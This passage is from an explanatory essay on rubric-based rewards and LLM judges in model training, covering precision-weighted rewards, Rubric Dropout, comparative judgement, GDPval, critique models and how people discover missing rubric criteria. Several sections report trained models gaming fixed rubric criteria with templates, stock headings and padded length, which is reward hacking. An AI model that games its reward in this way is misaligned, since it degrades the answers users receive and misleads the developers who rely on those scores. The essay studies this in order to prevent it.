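| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In writing, where tone matters most, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, so training on incomplete rubrics does not always make answers worse overall. However, the judges may have favored polish that human readers would find excessive. Whether they did is unknown because no people took part in the comparison.

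In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two obvious fixes, using the same base model and medical rubrics as Mahmoud's group. After ordinary rubric training, the model's answers beat the untrained model's in only 3.1% of rubric-free comparisons. Adding two general criteria, one against unnecessary material and one against factual errors, raised the win rate to 4.3%. Keeping the original criteria but increasing the weights of those about things to avoid raised it to 8.5%. The imbalance in weights is therefore not the whole explanation. The two added criteria, however, may have carried too little weight in a long rubric to make a difference.

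A different scoring rule worked much better. It splits an answer into sentences and has a judge decide whether each one is factually correct and contributes enough to some criterion. Precision is the share of sentences that pass both tests, and recall is the ordinary rubric score. In its simplest form, the reward is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

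A model trained with this reward won 68.0% of comparisons with the untrained model. The comparisons used the same rubric-free prompt that Mahmoud's group used. That prompt covers the qualities that the reward targets, but the win rate was also high with another prompt.

This rule could separate answers B and C, which the bank-account rubric cannot do, without the developer having to name condescension as a fault. If five of answer B's twenty or so sentences served no criterion, its precision would be 0.75 and its reward 0.86, while answer C could score 1. But the rule catches only faults that take up sentences of their own. "I am so deeply, truly sorry for the heartbreaking loss of your beloved father" would pass because it serves the condolence criterion. The rule would also discourage a considerate remark that no criterion covers.

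Criteria that forbid a fault can have side effects too. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K2 model partly by having it compare its own answers using rubrics, some of which discouraged hedging. In its 2025 technical report, Moonshot cautions that these rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. A model trained this way might learn to leave out qualifications that the user needs, such as "Requirements vary, so it's worth checking with the bank" in answer C.

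### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) proposes making rubrics harder to exploit by hiding part of them. At each training step, the software removes a new random selection of criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. It scores all answers to the same request on the same remaining criteria so that they can be compared fairly. The method is named after dropout, a technique that switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them.

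The reasoning is that a model can learn to exploit a criterion that never changes. A model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can score well on "well-organized" for every request, whatever the summary says. If the rubric omits that criterion half the time, the habit raises its score less reliably.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they used both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the largest medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. The scores below are from the stronger judge for the largest model, with the late score averaged over steps 400 to 600.

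| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed a medical model's best score, but it slowed the later decline. It helped more in science, but even with half the criteria dropped, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. Dropping about 60% of the medical criteria gave worse results than dropping none. The researchers got somewhat better results by dropping similarly worded criteria together, so that when one was dropped, a near-duplicate could not keep rewarding the same habit.

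The medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, but they ran the middle-sized medical model with about 50% dropout twice. The late score was 26.2% in the first run and 23.1% in the second, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The first run's three-point gain is the largest medical gain in the paper, and the second run showed no gain.

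Dropout cannot directly teach a model about a criterion that nobody wrote. Yang and colleagues show why in their own analysis, though they do not discuss missing criteria there. Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the difference between answer $i$'s verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict on it, and let $f$ be the share of criteria dropped. Before the division by the standard deviation, the average push on answer $i$ and the variance of that push are

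$$\mathbb{E}[u_i] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_{k,i} \qquad \text{Var}[u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

On average, dropout only shrinks the push by a constant factor, which the later division removes. The remaining effect is random variation, which is largest for answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Both sums include only the criteria on the list, so a missing criterion adds nothing to either.

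Answers B and C illustrate this without algebra. There are 20 ways to keep three of the bank-account rubric's six criteria, and B and C meet all three every time, so they tie at every step, just as they do with the full rubric. Dropout can separate two answers only if their verdicts differ on at least one criterion. It sometimes separates answers A and D, which tie on the full rubric because each fails a different one-point criterion.

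Dropout may still help indirectly. The test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics, so the better scores in science suggest that dropout can preserve some qualities missing from the training rubrics. It also kept the models' writing more varied. Without dropout, answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the length limit. A method that reduces such templates might also reduce the use of stock phrases of sympathy.

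The results by criterion type give little support for such a benefit to tone. With about 50% dropout, the largest medical model met 44.0% of HealthBench's context-awareness criteria, up from 31.3%. In communication, the category closest to tone, it met 35.9%, up from 35.4%.

*RubricArmor* (2026), which proposes repairing rubrics before training, argues that methods such as dropout do not fix defects in the rubric itself. In the case of the bereaved user, someone or something still has to notice that answer B is patronising and account for that in the reward, either before training or by revising the rubric during it.

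## Would a judge without a rubric notice more?

Removing the rubric is one way to let a judge react to the tone of answer B. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to try this. Their panel favoured the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but favoured the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. But a rubric also reminds the judge what to check and gives it terms for describing what it finds, so a judge without one may miss faults that the rubric would have caught. A developer can drop the rubric and ask which of two answers is better, keep it as guidance for a single overall rating, or ask the judge to write down whatever is wrong.

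### Choosing between two answers

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone argued that people are better at comparing things than at judging them one at a time. The English exam board AQA gives the example of height in its paper *Comparative Judgement* (2023). People are unlikely to guess a stranger's height correctly, but they can nearly always tell which of two people is taller.

Schools now use this method, called comparative judgement, to mark essays. A judge reads two essays, picks the better one and moves on to another pair. Each essay appears in several pairs, usually with different judges, and software turns all the choices into scores. In a common version of the statistical model, each piece of work has a quality $\theta$, and the probability that a judge prefers piece $i$ to piece $j$ is

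$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Suppose ten people compare answers B and C to the bereaved user, and eight choose C. The odds of 4 to 1 put C above B by $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If six out of ten also prefer C to the badly laid-out answer A, C is above A by $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41. Answer A is then 0.98 above B. Although nobody has compared A and B, the model predicts that about 73% of people would prefer A, whereas the six-item rubric put A below B.

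The method's main attraction is that none of the ten people had to explain what was wrong with B. The education writer David Didau argues that expert judgement is tacit, so experts who try to break it down into a mark scheme end up listing superficial features. A good writer may well use fronted adverbials, for example, but never sets out to use them. *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* cites a similar view from 1990, that a text has qualities beyond the sum of its countable elements, which only carefully chosen and trained readers can recognise. This is close to Sibley's position on grace and balance.

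Comparing answers may also make a fault easier to see. Answers B and C have the same steps, documents and letter, so the only difference a reader comparing them will find is how they address the user.

It is less clear how far school marking supports judging without criteria. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) compared several methods on English Language essays from GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England take at 16. They told judges making paired comparisons that "gut reaction/instinct is fine" and that they need not justify a choice. But they also told them to be guided by the exam's assessment objectives, one of which covers selecting and adapting "tone, style and register" for different purposes and audiences. These judges were experienced in applying criteria and still had them in mind. Judges can also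 compare essays one quality at a time, as they did with young learners' English in Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut's *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements*.

*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* raises the possibility that the scores are reliable because the method pools many quick judgements and processes them with a statistical model, not because judges make comparisons. A developer can easily collect many judgements from an LLM, but repeated judgements from one model share its biases in a way that judgements from a group of teachers do not.

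Comparison also shows only which answer is better, not whether it is good enough. If every answer in a batch patronises the user, one of them still ranks first. Exam providers can address this by linking batches. The company No More Marking says in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* that it has assessed nearly 3 million pieces of writing since 2017 and links its assessments so that scores are comparable over time. A developer could do something similar by including a few fixed answers of known quality in every batch.

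### Expert comparisons in GDPval

OpenAI used paired comparison for work that is hard to grade by checklist. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a reply to a customer. People with an average of 14 years in their occupation supplied the tasks from their own work.

For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, at least one by a person and one by a model. They ranked the pieces and wrote detailed justifications. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Besides correctness, the experts often considered structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance, without needing a separate rubric item for each.

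Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in what professionals value, and some is probably error, but we can't tell from the agreement rate how much is due to each. OpenAI also trained an automated grader to make the same kind of comparison. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five points less than they agreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders and do not consider the automated grader a full substitute.

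Removing labels did not make the comparison completely blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. An expert with an opinion about one of these models could have recognised it and let that opinion affect the grade.

A judge can use a rubric when comparing two pieces of work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, repeats GDPval's blind comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge. The judge is given the task's rubric along with both pieces of work. Across three judge models, each pair gave the same verdict on 72.3 to 77.2% of comparisons. This does not show that experts would agree with the models, which may share the same preferences.

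### Letting the judge weigh the list

The single 1-to-10 rating that Gunjal and colleagues tried is a compromise. The rubric labels each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, so the developer doesn't have to set exact numeric weights, such as making a usable letter worth three times as much as a condolence.

When Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each scoring method, the model trained on single ratings scored only slightly higher. According to an online summary of their results, it scored 31.2% on HealthBench, compared with 29.7% for the model trained on added-up verdicts. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the scores were 37.6% and 36.9%. These figures need some caution, because the summary's numbers imply a 22% improvement over rubric-free training on HealthBench, while the paper reports up to 31%.

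The rubric mattered more than how its criteria were combined. In another set of training runs, the judge always gave a single rating, but what it compared the answer with varied.

| Material given to the judge | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric based on people's own criteria | 34.8% |
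| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

But a poor rubric can be worse than none. When Gunjal and colleagues used the same four general criteria for every request (correct, complete, concise and useful), the trained model did badly. They attribute this to the criteria, which did not cover what each request needed.

HealthBench scores answers with physicians' rubrics, so a judge gets no credit for noticing something those rubrics omit. The table therefore shows that training with a specific rubric helps a model do well on other specific rubrics. It doesn't show whether a judge with more freedom would have noticed a patronising tone.

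Gunjal and colleagues come closer to answering this question because they tested the judges themselves. They took 3,027 health answers that clinicians had approved and had OpenAI's o3 make each one worse, for instance by removing a warning, adding an outdated fact or making the tone more dismissive. People checked that the altered versions were worse. Rubrics helped judges of every size to prefer the originals, and even rubrics written without a reference answer helped, though less. So for many ordinary faults, a judge with a rubric notices more than a judge without one. The paper does not report separate results for the answers whose tone was made worse.

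The single rating is also tied to the rubric, because the prompt asks the judge to rate an answer's overall quality "based on how well it satisfies the rubrics". Answers B and C both fully satisfy the bank-account rubric, so a judge that follows the prompt should give them the same rating. A judge that doesn't follow it might give B an 8 and C a 10, but the developer would not learn why.

### Asking what is wrong

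The developer can ask the judge for an open-ended critique instead of a score, or add a seventh question to the rubric, such as "Does the answer have any other problem that would matter to this reader? Quote the words." For answer B, the judge might quote "your father would be so proud of you!" and explain why it is out of place. OpenAI studied such critiques before rubric-based judges became common, and its results suggest two reasons why replies to the seventh question are hard to interpret.

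The first is that a model may detect a flaw without being able to describe it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, to answer yes or no to whether a summary had flaws, and to write a critique. In one example, the text was about a king in the video game Minecraft. The summary described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the game.

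The same model did all these tasks, so the researchers could compare how well it told good summaries from bad ones with how well it named the flaws. They found no clear trend that critiques caught up as models grew, and concluded that larger models still had relevant knowledge that their critiques left out. If that also applies to tone, a judge might prefer answer C to B but leave the field for other problems blank, so a blank field is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

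Even so, people who had a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than people working alone. In summaries deliberately written to mislead, they found the intended flaw 50% more often.

The other difficulty is that a model asked to find problems will also report some that don't exist. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded what they had changed. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques like those they ranked highly.

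CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each example. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than the contractors did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

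The researchers also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. Where the critic reported a problem, they asked people to look again, and in 24% of cases the reviewers found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, they found such a problem 6% of the time. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group, but a developer would want it to select answers for a second look.

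These models are old, and current ones probably make fewer false claims. The trade-off still matters when serious faults are rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 answers have a serious fault that the rubric doesn't name. A critic that reports 80% of these faults and wrongly objects to 20% of the other answers would flag 40 bad answers and 190 good ones, so only about one complaint in six would be right. The rates are invented, but they show why a developer should be cautious about deducting points automatically for whatever appears in the field. For answer B, the critic might complain about the tone, the lack of advice on joint accounts and the missing postal address in the letter, and a person can see at once which of these matters.

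### How well do judges recognise good writing?

All three methods depend on the judge having good taste. An LLM can be very good at finding errors and still prefer the worse of two error-free condolence messages.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Correctness* with 1,800 pairs of texts, two-thirds in English and the rest in Chinese. Twenty models wrote the texts in response to requests for 51 kinds of writing, from poems and film scripts to apology letters and eulogies. The researchers removed texts with factual mistakes, bad grammar or clear departures from the request. They also removed pairs that differed greatly in length. Trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, where 1 meant correct but formulaic and 3 meant fit for publication. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores were at least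 a point apart.

Fourteen LLM judges then chose the better text in each pair. Their average accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Judge | English | Chinese | English poetry | English scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 68.7% | 62.5% | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 61.0% | 56.0% | 64.0% | 43.5% |
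| OpenAI o3, high effort | 48.1% | 42.0% | 72.0% | 21.7% |

One judge chose the script that annotators preferred only 22% of the time, well below chance, so it usually favored the one they liked less. Reasoning before the verdict did not improve accuracy overall, and judges that did well in one genre often did badly in another.

The genre closest to the bank-account answer is functional documents, which includes apology letters, eulogies and product manuals. The fourteen judges averaged about 62% accuracy on these in English and 46% in Chinese. A developer using such a judge to choose between answers B and C could have only modest confidence in the result in English, and in Chinese would do better choosing at random.

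These scores have several limitations. The judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The annotators had eight hours of training and detailed guidelines for each genre, whereas the judges had only a prompt to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance, so some of their choices may have been reasonable by another standard. That prompt also gave the judges some criteria, and "emotional resonance" could lead a judge to favour answer B.

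RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small model trained to write out its reasoning before comparing texts, did much better, with 81.8% accuracy in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The paper's abstract gives 81.8% as the accuracy of this type of model in general, but two others of the same type scored between 50% and 63%. So at least one model could predict the annotators' preferences fairly well, but explicit reasoning alone does not explain why.

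### Length and style

A judge without a rubric may also fall back on qualities that are easy to see. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models trained on people's preferences tend to pick up superficial cues such as length and formatting. Feuer and colleagues also find that LLM judges favour style over accuracy and safety. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes rubric-based rewards as less prone to over-optimisation than overall preference scores. Mahmoud and colleagues' results show that rubrics can reward length too, but under a rubric an answer at least needs particular content to earn points.

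Answer B is longer and warmer than answer C. If a rubric-free judge likes either quality for its own sake, B may win more comfortably than it would have tied under the rubric. A developer can estimate the effect of length by adding a term to the model for paired comparisons:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma\,(\ell_i - \ell_j)$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of an answer and $\gamma$ is the advantage that each extra unit of length brings. With enough comparisons, the developer can estimate $\gamma$ and rank models as if their answers were equally long. But longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more of what the reader needs, and this correction would remove some of the credit they deserve. The method also works only for biases that the developer has thought of and can measure. For example, correcting for a preference for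 gushing answers would require a way to measure gushing, which the developer could also add to the rubric.

The wording of the prompt can have the opposite effect, as Mahmoud and colleagues' instruction about long lists with several mistakes did. Such an instruction can act as a criterion that nobody weighted or tested.

### Checking a preference and acting on it

Without a rubric, a judge can take into account a fault that no criterion names. If eight out of ten judges choose C over B, the rubric's tie was probably wrong. The cause might be the opening, the slogan, the praise at the end or the length. To find out, the developer could put one of B's lines back into C and run the comparison again, but would first have to guess which line to try.

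A preference is also hard to check. If a judge marks "documents needed" as met when the answer contains no documents, anyone can see the mistake. If it prefers B to C, a person who disagrees can only state the opposite preference, and GDPval's experts disagreed with each other on 29% of comparisons. Examiners face this problem when a pupil asks why an essay got a low mark. Walland and Benton report that lack of transparency is a recognised concern about comparative judgement, and they developed an alternative called levels-only marking, in which markers choose a level for each assessment objective but skip the slow work of deciding on an exact mark within it. The time saved can be used to have more than one marker assess each essay, and the pupil still gets a separate result for each objective.

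In GDPval, OpenAI needed the experts' written reasons to learn why GPT-5 lost, because the rankings only showed how often it did. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the reasons by subject and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. They then wrote a prompt telling the model to convert its files to images and check the layout before submitting them. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and it reduced the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

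## How do people find missing criteria by reading outputs?

A developer can look for missing criteria much as Patwardhan and colleagues looked for GPT-5's weaknesses. People read a sample of outputs, write down what is wrong with each one, and sort their notes into kinds of fault that a rubric can name. It helps to do this before finishing the rubric, even though the rubric is meant to save people from reading outputs, because people who write criteria without seeing outputs leave things out and later change their minds about some of what they wrote.

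### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people, all of whom had built products on language models, write criteria for a small task. For each of 100 tweets, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to name up to three well-known people or things, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags.

The participants had up to 40 minutes to use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, collects the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades on outputs, and then searches for automatic checks that agree with those grades. Six had the tool suggest criteria straight away, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded some outputs before choosing any criteria.

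Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also changed what their existing criteria meant. For example, two of them had required every item on the model's list to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they required only most items to be. Another participant noticed that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and had to decide whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable.

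People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out what their criteria are. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant who started with the suggested criteria said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Another, who graded first, found rules that were not in the prompt.

Developers can find a missing criterion by reading outputs, but reading them can also lead developers to weaken a criterion to fit the model's faults. For example, a developer might add "does not tell the user how they feel" after reading answer B, then relax it because the model does this in most of its answers. Old grades can also become inconsistent with new criteria. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, just to be consistent with their earlier grades.

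Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before people have judged outputs, but a study of nine people doing one simple task cannot prove that. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by the suggested criteria, and one of them found that the suggestions covered everything they wanted. Still, most participants changed their criteria within the hour, even though they were experienced developers and the task was easy and did not involve grieving users.

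In a separate test in the same paper, checks for a sensible list of criteria missed most of the bad outputs. A model extracted details from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient calls, and two of the researchers graded its outputs. They chose three criteria: the word count, the presence of six required fields, and the absence of personal information. EvalGen's checks for these criteria rejected only 9 of the 27 outputs they had graded as bad. The other 18 passed either because their faults fell outside the three criteria or because the checks misjudged them.

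### What people add after reading

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) separated the criteria people write before reading outputs from those they write afterward. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. They read a request, such as one for dietary advice about Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. Then they read answers from three models and added or revised criteria. Five LLMs did the same exercise.

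These are the average numbers of criteria that each dietitian wrote on some of the subjects.

| Subject of the criteria | Before reading answers | Added or revised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Follow-up questions for the user | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Understandable wording | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Encouragement | 0 | 0.8 |

The last column counts only new and revised criteria, so the low figure for follow-up questions does not mean that the dietitians dropped that requirement. The zeros matter more, because they mean that none of the five asked for understandable wording or encouragement until they had read some answers, although both matter to patients and dietitians work with patients. They first focused on what the answer should contain. The teachers differed somewhat, writing an average of 0.8 criteria each about positive support before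 reading answers and 1.4 afterwards.

Szymanski and colleagues report that experts added criteria about encouragement after seeing answers with an encouraging tone, so good answers can reveal missing criteria. The experts also added criteria in response to mistakes. When an answer about weight loss recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, the dietitian added a criterion that ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling.

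The LLMs mostly wrote criteria that repeated the request or the answers, and added none about missing or faulty content. For example, one LLM criterion required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian added a criterion against using the term. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave them a single plain instruction, so the result is weak evidence about whether better software could find missing criteria.

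Reading answers also has a drawback. The criteria of experts, lay people and LLMs became more alike after reading, because everyone wrote about features the answers had. If three answers all have clear headings, headings start to seem essential, and people overlook a useful question that none of the answers asked. People should therefore write down what they expect of a good answer before they read, and keep that list. A bereavement counsellor might write "does not assume that the death was a shock" in advance, then add a criterion about slogans after reading answer B.

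Developers should therefore treat a rubric written before anyone has read outputs as a first draft, even if experts wrote it. Teachers of writing came to a similar view long before LLM judges. In *What We Really Value* (2003), Bob Broad proposed dynamic criteria mapping, in which teachers discuss real student texts and a researcher records what they say they value and sorts it into criteria. Shankar and colleagues compare criteria drift to the way instructors update a rubric as they discover which errors are common.

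### From free notes to named faults

The usual method for sorting such notes comes from grounded theory, an approach to social research that Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. Researchers using it build their categories from the material instead of choosing them beforehand. Shankar and colleagues used two of its techniques, open coding and axial coding, to analyse what their study participants said.

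The developer first draws a random sample of outputs within each type of request, so that the rarer types are included. The best place to look for a missing criterion is among answers that get full marks and still annoy a reader. Reading only the low-scoring answers would miss answer B, which scored 12/12. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) instead built its list of faults from discussions between models that ended in a wrong answer, and it acknowledges that the list does not capture every problem in discussions that ended in a right one.

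In open coding, a reader writes a short note about each problem instead of choosing from a list. The reader should quote the offending words and explain why they are wrong for this user, because a note like "bad tone" is of little use later. Here are five invented notes on answers like answer B.

| | Request | Words in the answer | Reader's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A widow wants to end her husband's phone contract | "You must be heartbroken." | She didn't say so. She asked about a contract. |
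| 2 | A man is cancelling his late father's car insurance | "Great news: you could be due a refund!" | Sounds like an advert. |
| 3 | A woman wants to stop her late mother's magazine subscription | "She'd be so proud of how you're handling this." | How would it know? And it's a magazine. |
| 4 | A man wants to redirect his late brother's post | "Your stress-free, two-step journey" | It's a form. |
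| 5 | A woman asks when her late husband's pension will be paid | "It's normal to feel guilty about asking about money." | She never said she felt guilty. She might now. |

In axial coding, the reader compares the notes and groups those that describe the same fault. Notes 1 and 5 quote different words, but in both cases the answer attributes to the user a feeling she has not mentioned. In notes 2 and 4, the reader objects to advertising language. Note 3 could go into a group of its own for unearned praise. But the reader's first objection there was to the model's claim to know what a dead woman would feel, so the note can join notes 1 and 5 if that group covers claims about anyone's feelings.

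The developer could also put all five notes into one group called "patronising", but two readers would often disagree about what belonged in it. Five separate groups, one for each phrase, would be easy to apply but would miss any new phrases the next model used. Two groups are a reasonable compromise here, though another hundred notes might change that.

Each group then needs a definition, an example, and a near miss, which is something that resembles the fault but is acceptable.

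| | Presumed feelings | Sales talk |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The answer states what the user or someone close to them feels, or would feel, and the user has not said so | The answer promotes a task or its result in the language of advertising |
| Example | "It's normal to feel guilty about asking about money." | "Your stress-free, two-step journey" |
| Near miss | "I'm sorry to hear that your husband has died." | "You may be due a refund." |
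| Why the near miss is acceptable | It expresses sympathy without saying how she feels | It states a useful fact plainly |

Next, a second reader labels a fresh set of answers using only these definitions, while the first reader labels the same set separately. Suppose one answer says "This is a difficult time." The first reader marks it as presumed feelings, but the second takes it as ordinary politeness. They discuss it, decide it is acceptable, and add it to the near misses. They repeat this with fresh sets until they mostly agree.

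They also need a measure of agreement, and a simple percentage can mislead them. Suppose each reader finds presumed feelings in 20 out of 100 answers, and their labels match on 88. If they had chosen their 20 answers at random, the labels would still have matched on about 68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the labels match, and $p_e$ is the share expected to match by chance, given how often each reader uses the label. In this case $\kappa$ is (0.88 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. A $\kappa$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

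If each reader instead finds sales talk in only 6 answers, and their labels again match on 88, every match is an answer that neither reader marked. They never agree on an instance of the fault, and kappa is −0.06, although the percentage agreement is unchanged.

Once the faults have names, the developer can count them. *Failure modes*, a guide to a testing module for the web publishing system Drupal, says that a team can act on the same named fault appearing on nine of forty questions, but not on forty scattered notes. The module has no predefined faults, so each team has to build its own list. The labels don't affect scores, which is a sensible precaution because a named fault still needs testing before it becomes a criterion.

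### Taxonomies of agents' failures and rubrics' faults

A failure taxonomy is a set of named and defined kinds of failure seen in a system's outputs. Cemri and colleagues (2025) built one called MAST for multi-agent systems, in which several LLMs divide a task and pass work to one another. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they analysed 150 traces (records of everything the agents did) with the help of expert annotators. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88.

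The faults in MAST are fairly concrete, and an annotator can usually point to where one occurred in the record. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists most of them, including repeating a step, ignoring another agent's input, and stopping before the task is finished. Cemri and colleagues then extended the labels to a much larger collection. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that this collection contains 1,642 traces and that an LLM labelled them.

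Later researchers have found failures that MAST does not describe well. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups of agents had to estimate probabilities, and one group seeking consensus settled on a middle value. No single MAST entry fit this failure cleanly, so the paper chose the closest, 2.4. It calls that entry "state desynchronization", but *Think Locally, Explain Globally* lists 2.4 as "information withholding". People who borrow a taxonomy need its full definitions, because they may use different labels for the same entry.

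Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) built RIFT, a taxonomy of faults in rubrics themselves, by having three experts examine 85 rubrics from five collections, some written by people and others by LLMs. In the first round, the experts wrote free-form criticisms of 25 rubrics, GPT-5.2 proposed a list of faults from these criticisms, and the experts revised it. In each of three more rounds, they labelled new rubrics with the current list, noted any faults it did not cover, and revised it again. The final list has eight kinds of fault, and average agreement (kappa) was 0.64.

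One of the eight is a missing criterion, which Qi and colleagues define as a checkable requirement that the request implies but the rubric omits. In their example, a user asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only professional tone, grammar and spelling. They found this fault in 47% of the human-written rubrics and 37% of the LLM-written ones. The percentages suggest samples of only about 19 and 30 rubrics, so the difference may be due to chance.

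These figures probably understate the problem, because annotators check whether the rubric covers the requirements in the request, which they can do without reading any answers. The request about the bank account implies correct steps and a letter, and the six-item rubric has both, so an annotator might well pass it. They would have to read the answers to notice the slogans and presumed feelings.

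Someone who has just read answer B risks another of the eight faults, writing a subjective criterion. Qi and colleagues call a criterion subjective if it relies on a word such as "clear" or "appropriate" and gives the judge nothing to anchor it. "The tone is appropriate" would be an example. They found such criteria in 53% of the human-written rubrics and 87% of the LLM-written ones. By their rules, adding examples of what does and does not qualify removes the fault, even if the word remains somewhat subjective. The near misses from the coding can serve as these examples.

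Qi and colleagues also gave the taxonomy to LLMs and had them look for the same faults in 50 other rubrics. Using the majority answer from five attempts, GPT-5.2 reached an F1 score (precision and recall combined) of 0.71 for missing criteria, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.48. Declaring every rubric incomplete would have scored about 0.55, and only GPT-5.2 beat that.

### Faults in prose

Readers who know that a sentence is wrong but cannot say why can often still fix it. Their edit records where the fault is and how to fix it, and the fault can be named later. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty et al., 2024) used professional writers' edits of AI prose in this way. The resulting taxonomy of faults includes poor syntax, lack of specificity, clichés, needless flourishes and unnecessary exposition. Answer C is an edit of answer B, so a developer can compare the two, list the deleted lines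 and sort them, even if the editor never explained the deletions.

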